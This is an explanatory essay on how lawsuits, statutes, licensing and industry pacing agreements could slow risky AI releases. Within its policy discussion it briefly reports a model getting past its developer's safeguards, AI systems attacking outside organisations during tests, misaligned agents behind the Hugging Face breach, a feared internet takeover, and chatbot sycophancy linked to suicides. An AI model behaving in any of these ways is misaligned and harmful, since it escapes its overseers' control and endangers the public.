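Statutes and court orders bind a company more firmly than its own safety framework, which it can rewrite. Governments can make a company pay for harm its products cause after release, impose duties on how it builds and sells them, or require permission before launch.

### How much of the harm a company must pay for

In the invented example without a rival, a month's wait costs the company $30 million and cuts the chance of serious harm by ten percentage points. The harm would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $400 million. If the law makes the company pay a share, *x*, of other people's losses, waiting saves it:

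10% × ($50m + *x* × $400m)

The saving reaches $30 million when *x* is 62.5%. A company will release if it expects to pay less than 62.5% and wait if it expects to pay more. Even under a law that entitles victims to full compensation, a company may expect to pay less than 62.5%.

| What happens under a law of full compensation | Company's saving from waiting | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| It pays everything immediately | $45m | Wait |
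| Victims prove only half of their losses in court | $25m | Release |
| It pays everything five years later, and values money at 10% less for each year of delay | $29.8m | Release |
| It goes bankrupt after losing $200m | $20m | Release |

Courts can partly correct the first two problems. If victims prove only half of their losses, awards of 1.25 times the proven amount would bring the company's payments back to 62.5% of the losses, and interest on late payments would remove the gain from delay. Bankruptcy is harder to correct, because a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms. But Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, so liability is weakest for the largest harms.

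It is also weaker when there is competition. With the rival from the earlier example, waiting costs the company $50 million, so it would choose to wait only if it had to pay at least 112.5% of other people's losses.

### Two families in court

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her allegations included negligence and a defective product. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) describes the decision that let the case continue. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

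In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case, which leaves those questions undecided. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The two companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers do not include the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), so other companies can't tell how much such a case costs.

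Google was a defendant because it had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The families argued that Google had helped to develop the product. Claims like this partly address the bankruptcy problem, since a start-up's wealthy partner may have to pay when the start-up can't.

Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats before it settled the teen suicide lawsuits (eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*). The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but the company was also under pressure from politicians and bad publicity.

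The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California on August 26, 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Even if both statements are true, the rest of the conversations could still have made things worse.

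### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

A family suing over a death normally has to show that it would probably not have happened without the company's fault. That can be impossible even when a product has caused deaths. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of suicides in a group of users from 10 to 13. It caused three of the deaths, but each of the 13 has a 77% chance of being one that would have happened anyway. If the families had only these figures as evidence, all 13 would lose.

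Chat records can give a family much better evidence than averages across users, because they preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote. They are less useful to people who never used the product. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

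The California cases also depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that it was defective, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules for products don't apply (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). If the courts agree, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and internal warnings about sycophancy would matter much more.

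The courts are moving slowly. In February 2026, a judge joined the Raine case with 11 others and put all 12 on hold until they had a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). In August, the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the litigation could last for years and grow to 50 or more cases. By December there were 33 cases.

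Coordination saves the courts from hearing the same evidence 33 times, but it delays the first verdict. The Raine case is already 15 months old, and OpenAI has replaced its leading model several times since the family sued. Delay weakens the deterrent, because a product manager who expects to change jobs in two years has little reason to worry about a verdict five years away.

### Lawsuits by the states

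State attorneys general have an easier route than the families, because to prove deception a state generally has to show that a company misled consumers, not that a chatbot caused a particular death. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI separately, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes further allegations about sycophancy, children's data and insufficient safety testing. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. However, a company can avoid liability for deception by promising less, without making its product any safer.

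Florida sued OpenAI in June. In September it asked a judge for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the company from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). After Florida filed the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. The pause is weak evidence that the lawsuit changed OpenAI's behaviour, because one of those models had just got past the company's safeguards.

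A settlement with Meta shows that states can win both money and product changes. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general and change its apps. The case concerned teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, not chatbots, but the states had made similar claims about engagement and children's data. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement includes no finding that it harmed anyone.

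Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the company's payment under its teen social media settlement at about $18 billion over ten years, while *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts it at $17.1 billion. By Meta's figures, about $12.7 billion is guaranteed, or roughly $1.3 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2024 revenue of more than $160 billion. The payment alone might not change Meta's choices, but the settlement also requires a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, which they need a parent's permission to turn off, and a default block on their use of the apps between midnight and 6 a.m.

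Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching amounts, in which case it would also tighten its own time limits. This condition gives Meta a way to avoid almost a third of the bill. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The argument serves Meta's interests but is reasonable, and the condition resembles the common rule in the race models.

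An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, though the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see the results.

### A suit to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Such an order would bind the companies before anyone is hurt and however much money a delay costs, so it would replace their own weighing of costs.

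The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta allege five unlawful practices under California's law against unfair business practices, including developing artificial general intelligence and AI that improves itself (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the community. As evidence, they cite executives' own warnings and attacks by AI systems on outside organisations during tests. When the suit was filed, the companies had not yet responded and no court had ruled on the claims.

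The executives' statements are useful evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but they don't prove that building AI is illegal. California's law also lets a private group sue only if it has lost money or property, although the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that diverting staff to fight a company's practice can count as such a loss. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue before a disaster happened. A judge may also hesitate to settle a question of national policy in a single case. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) notes that Congress has stopped short of regulating AI, but that the Democrats who won control of it in November stress the need to do so.

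### What the statutes require

Several laws already impose duties without waiting for a victim to sue.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new leading model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
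| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | €15m or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| New York's companion-chatbot law | November 5, 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person | $15,000 a day |
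| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | January 1, 2026 | Have a procedure for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexual content from them | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It makes a voluntary framework enforceable, since the state can fine a company that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them. But the company still writes the rules, and it may weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

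The fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. The company in the example gains $25 million by releasing immediately and would keep $24 million after a $1 million fine. European fines are large enough to affect the decision. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI earns about $40 billion a year, and 3% of that is $1.2 billion. A company facing a fine of that size would give up a $25 million gain if releasing immediately raised its chance of paying the fine by just over two percentage points.

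The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble California's less strict law. The amended act requires companies to describe how they manage such risks but no longer prohibits release on those grounds.

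In May 2026, European lawmakers also agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The postponement does not cover the rules for general-purpose models. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies can't be sure how long those laws will last.

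The companion laws deal with harms that safety frameworks leave out, but some of their remedies are weak. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a flattering reply came from an AI did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Reminding users every three hours that the chatbot is an AI will probably do little more. Crisis referrals may help more, but OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine over 100 of them before he died by suicide. Neither law directly limits sycophancy or requires a company to measure whether its chatbot makes users more isolated.

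### Protection for employees who report danger

Under SB 53, companies may not punish employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

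The protection has gaps that matter for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. The law doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, and Tomek Korbak's dispute was over how he communicated with METR. The law also doesn't protect an employee who tells a journalist about shortened tests. Someone who works on sycophancy might not count as a protected employee, because the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. More general employment laws may still protect these people if they report illegal conduct to a public authority.

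The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

### Permission before release

Under a permission rule, the company no longer makes the release decision alone. An official who counted everyone's gains and losses would make the company in the example wait, because waiting leaves people $15 million better off in total. This would work even if the company was too poor to pay for the harm. It would also work if the company had a rival, as long as the rule applied to both.

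No US law requires such permission, but the government has come close to requiring it in practice. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a de facto licensing system.

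This is the clearest evidence that government can change a release decision quickly. Anthropic withdrew products it was already selling, while the Raine family has waited 15 months for a trial. To judge whether the decisions were good, outsiders would need to know what danger the officials saw and what changed in the 19 days before they let the models return.

### Objections to stricter rules

Complying with rules can take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. A $5 million compliance programme would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year, but about 0.01% of OpenAI's. Large companies might therefore welcome rules that keep competitors out, and regulators may come to depend on those companies for technical advice. Revenue thresholds such as the one in SB 53 address much of the burden on small firms, but they don't prevent large companies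 from influencing the rules that apply to themselves.

In response to Florida, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The request is sensible on safety grounds, as the race models suggest, but it is also a convenient argument against a court order that would bind only OpenAI.

Requiring permission can also delay products that would help people. In the version of the example where users lose $20 million of benefit during the month, people are better off overall if the company releases at once. An official may still refuse, because the public will blame the official for a disaster but won't notice the patients who would have got a better diagnosis a month sooner. A fixed deadline for objections would limit this problem if the company could release the product when officials hadn't objected by then. A staggered release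 would also limit it, by giving some users the product while testing continues.

The most serious objection in the United States to letting the government hold back models for safety reasons is that it could use this power arbitrarily, for example to punish a company it dislikes. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June was already in dispute with the company over military use of Claude, and a federal judge later found that it had retaliated unlawfully. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it hard to tell whether a restriction is meant to protect safety or punish a company. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring published tests and written reasons for each refusal, and by providing a quick appeal to a court.

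## Proposals for companies to slow down together

In the invented example with a rival, waiting costs a company $50 million if it waits alone but $30 million if both wait, because neither loses customers to the other. Whether the lower cost changes their decisions depends on how much of the harm they expect to pay for. The table compares each outcome with what a company would get if both released at once.

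| | Company pays for all the harm | Company pays only for its own losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | gains $15m | loses $25m |
| Company waits alone | loses $5m | loses $45m |
| Company releases alone | gains $20m | gains $20m |
| Penalty needed to make it wait | more than $5m | more than $45m |

Companies that pay for all the harm would sign an agreement to wait, but would need a modest penalty to keep them to it. Companies that pay only for their own losses would refuse to sign, and a government would need a penalty nine times as large to make them wait. If inspectors caught only half of the companies that broke the rule, both penalties would have to double.

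A voluntary agreement can therefore help only if the accident would cost the company itself between $300 million and $500 million. Above $500 million, cutting the chance of the accident by ten percentage points is worth over $50 million to the company, so it should wait even if its rival doesn't. Below $300 million, waiting isn't worthwhile even if the rival waits too.

### From a letter to a draft law

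On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or release more capable AI. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Nolan (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

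They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This is useful testimony about the pressure that race models assume, because it comes from people who help to set the pace at rival companies. It is also convenient for their employers, because it attributes the companies' haste to the race.

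OpenAI endorsed the letter but expected the world to need pacing only "at some point in the future". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for preparing early because companies and governments may otherwise be unable to coordinate when they need to.

By September, Dario Amodei thought it was time for companies to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

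The essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

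In Gan's race model, the value of a delay depends on what researchers learn during it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught them little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study it. The argument is plausible, but it gives no way to tell when researchers have learned enough.

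On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised four layers of safety controls, with internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

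The accord contains no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is a little harsh, since a good audit can make a fast company safer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to hold back risky training. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it this way. It can still use the model for other purposes during that time, such as safety research.

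*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a different proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made on the same day. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What would trigger a delay | What would enforce it |
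|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to slow automated AI development | To be worked out | A later decision that slowing is necessary | Nothing yet |
| Amodei's essay, September | The rate of unchecked progress | Outside evaluators inside each company | Safeguards that are not ready | Company promises at first, then governments |
| White House accord, September | Nothing about speed | Company staff, auditors and boards | No trigger tied to speed | No penalties |
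| Amodei's essay, November | Risky training, and the use of new models to build better ones | Outside testers and evaluators inside each company | A much stronger model, or training that officials consider too risky | Law |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Its own use of a new model to build better ones | Anthropic, with its outside evaluators | The end of training | Anthropic's promise |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | How far AI may exceed human ability | Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate | Reaching an agreed limit | Agreement between companies |

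Amodei's November plan is the only proposal that would give officials the power to stop a company that disagrees with them. OpenAI's limits would also need an outside judge, because otherwise each company would decide whether its own safeguards were adequate, which is a weakness of existing safety frameworks.

### A limit measured in perplexity

Limiting a model's ability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model text it wasn't trained on and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, its uncertainty was the same as in a choice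 between four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because a company can calculate it early, before turning a model into an assistant. Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

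A company could, for instance, exclude the kind of text used in the test from its training data. The model would then predict that text badly and stay within the limit while improving at everything else. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice of measure, because any single measure will restrict some developers more than others, but Kaplan's objections are still good. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of hacking, biology and AI research would be harder to game, though it would leave the companies with more to disagree about.

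### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day his first essay came out. Six days later, on September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. The subscribers say that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

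The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. This may weaken the case, because four executives can endorse the same idea without agreeing to do anything in particular.

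Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies want protection from competitors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

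The suspicion is reasonable, because a safety agreement could be profitable for the companies even if it made nobody safer. New models are expensive to develop and soon go out of date, as GPT-5 did. If every company released new models half as often, each could sell its existing ones for longer and spend less on replacing them.

Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the agencies that enforce it. Companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert doubted that the law allows officials to weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about professional engineers who had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous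 buildings, but the court rejected that argument.

If the government imposed the limit itself, companies wouldn't need an exemption, because they wouldn't be making an agreement with one another. This is a strong practical argument for Amodei's November plan over a private pact.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Suppose a company pledges half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. It would give away $200 billion if it made a profit of $1.4 trillion, and nothing if it made $10 billion. Such a promise costs a company little now, because it will probably never have to pay.

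The promise is meant to make losing a race less damaging, which lowers the risk of disaster in the race model by Bova and colleagues. Each company can also make the promise alone, without an agreement between rivals.

But the clause covers only money, and the developer of the most powerful AI might also gain political influence that it has not promised to share. A court would have to enforce the promise against one of the richest companies in history. The clause also would not affect ordinary release decisions, such as the one in the example, where the prize is $20 million.

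### Who would gain from a common limit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Trump has made almost the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either could happen, depending on the details of the law. Smaller competitors could catch up if only companies ahead of today's best models had to slow down. But if every developer had to pay for embedded evaluators, the largest companies would find it easiest to comply.

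A limit that binds only American companies could also help foreign ones. In the example, waiting is still worthwhile for companies that pay for all the harm if each loses no more than $15 million to competitors outside the agreement. Amodei hopes to keep such losses small. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that his September essay proposes both pressure on China and a deal. The United States would restrict chip exports, protect its companies' secrets better and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It would also seek a deal with China that required safety tests and limited how fast AI improves AI.

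Whether Chinese companies would catch up during an American slowdown depends partly on how they make progress. If they rely heavily on distillation, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. If they mainly rely on their own research, they would close the gap. Amodei acknowledges that China's compliance would be hard to verify.

Verification is difficult even inside one American company. An embedded evaluator would easily notice a training run that uses thousands of chips, but might struggle to check a 14-day wait. For example, if an engineer asks a new model to repair a tool that both safety and capability researchers use, it is unclear whether the company has broken its promise to wait. Evaluators also need frank answers from staff, and OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak may have made those harder to get.

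### Too much delay or too little

A slowdown can lead to deaths if it postpones medical advances. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a year's delay could mean many more deaths. Delaying only the use of new models to build better ones would do less harm, because doctors could keep using existing models and might even get the new one on time.

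Other critics think the proposals would barely slow companies down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, while the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to about 12 to 18 months.

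The legal limit would therefore provide roughly the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September, while Anthropic's own promise would provide far less. These totals are too high, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

In Anthropic's defence, the 14 days are an experiment that none of its rivals has to copy, and the company has also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month gap.

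Amodei also argues that Anthropic influences its rivals by example, since they copy safety practices that help it recruit staff. He adds that a company in the lead has more influence. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example from second place too, which Amodei concedes to some extent. If so, Anthropic could slow down further by itself without losing all its influence over how others build AI.
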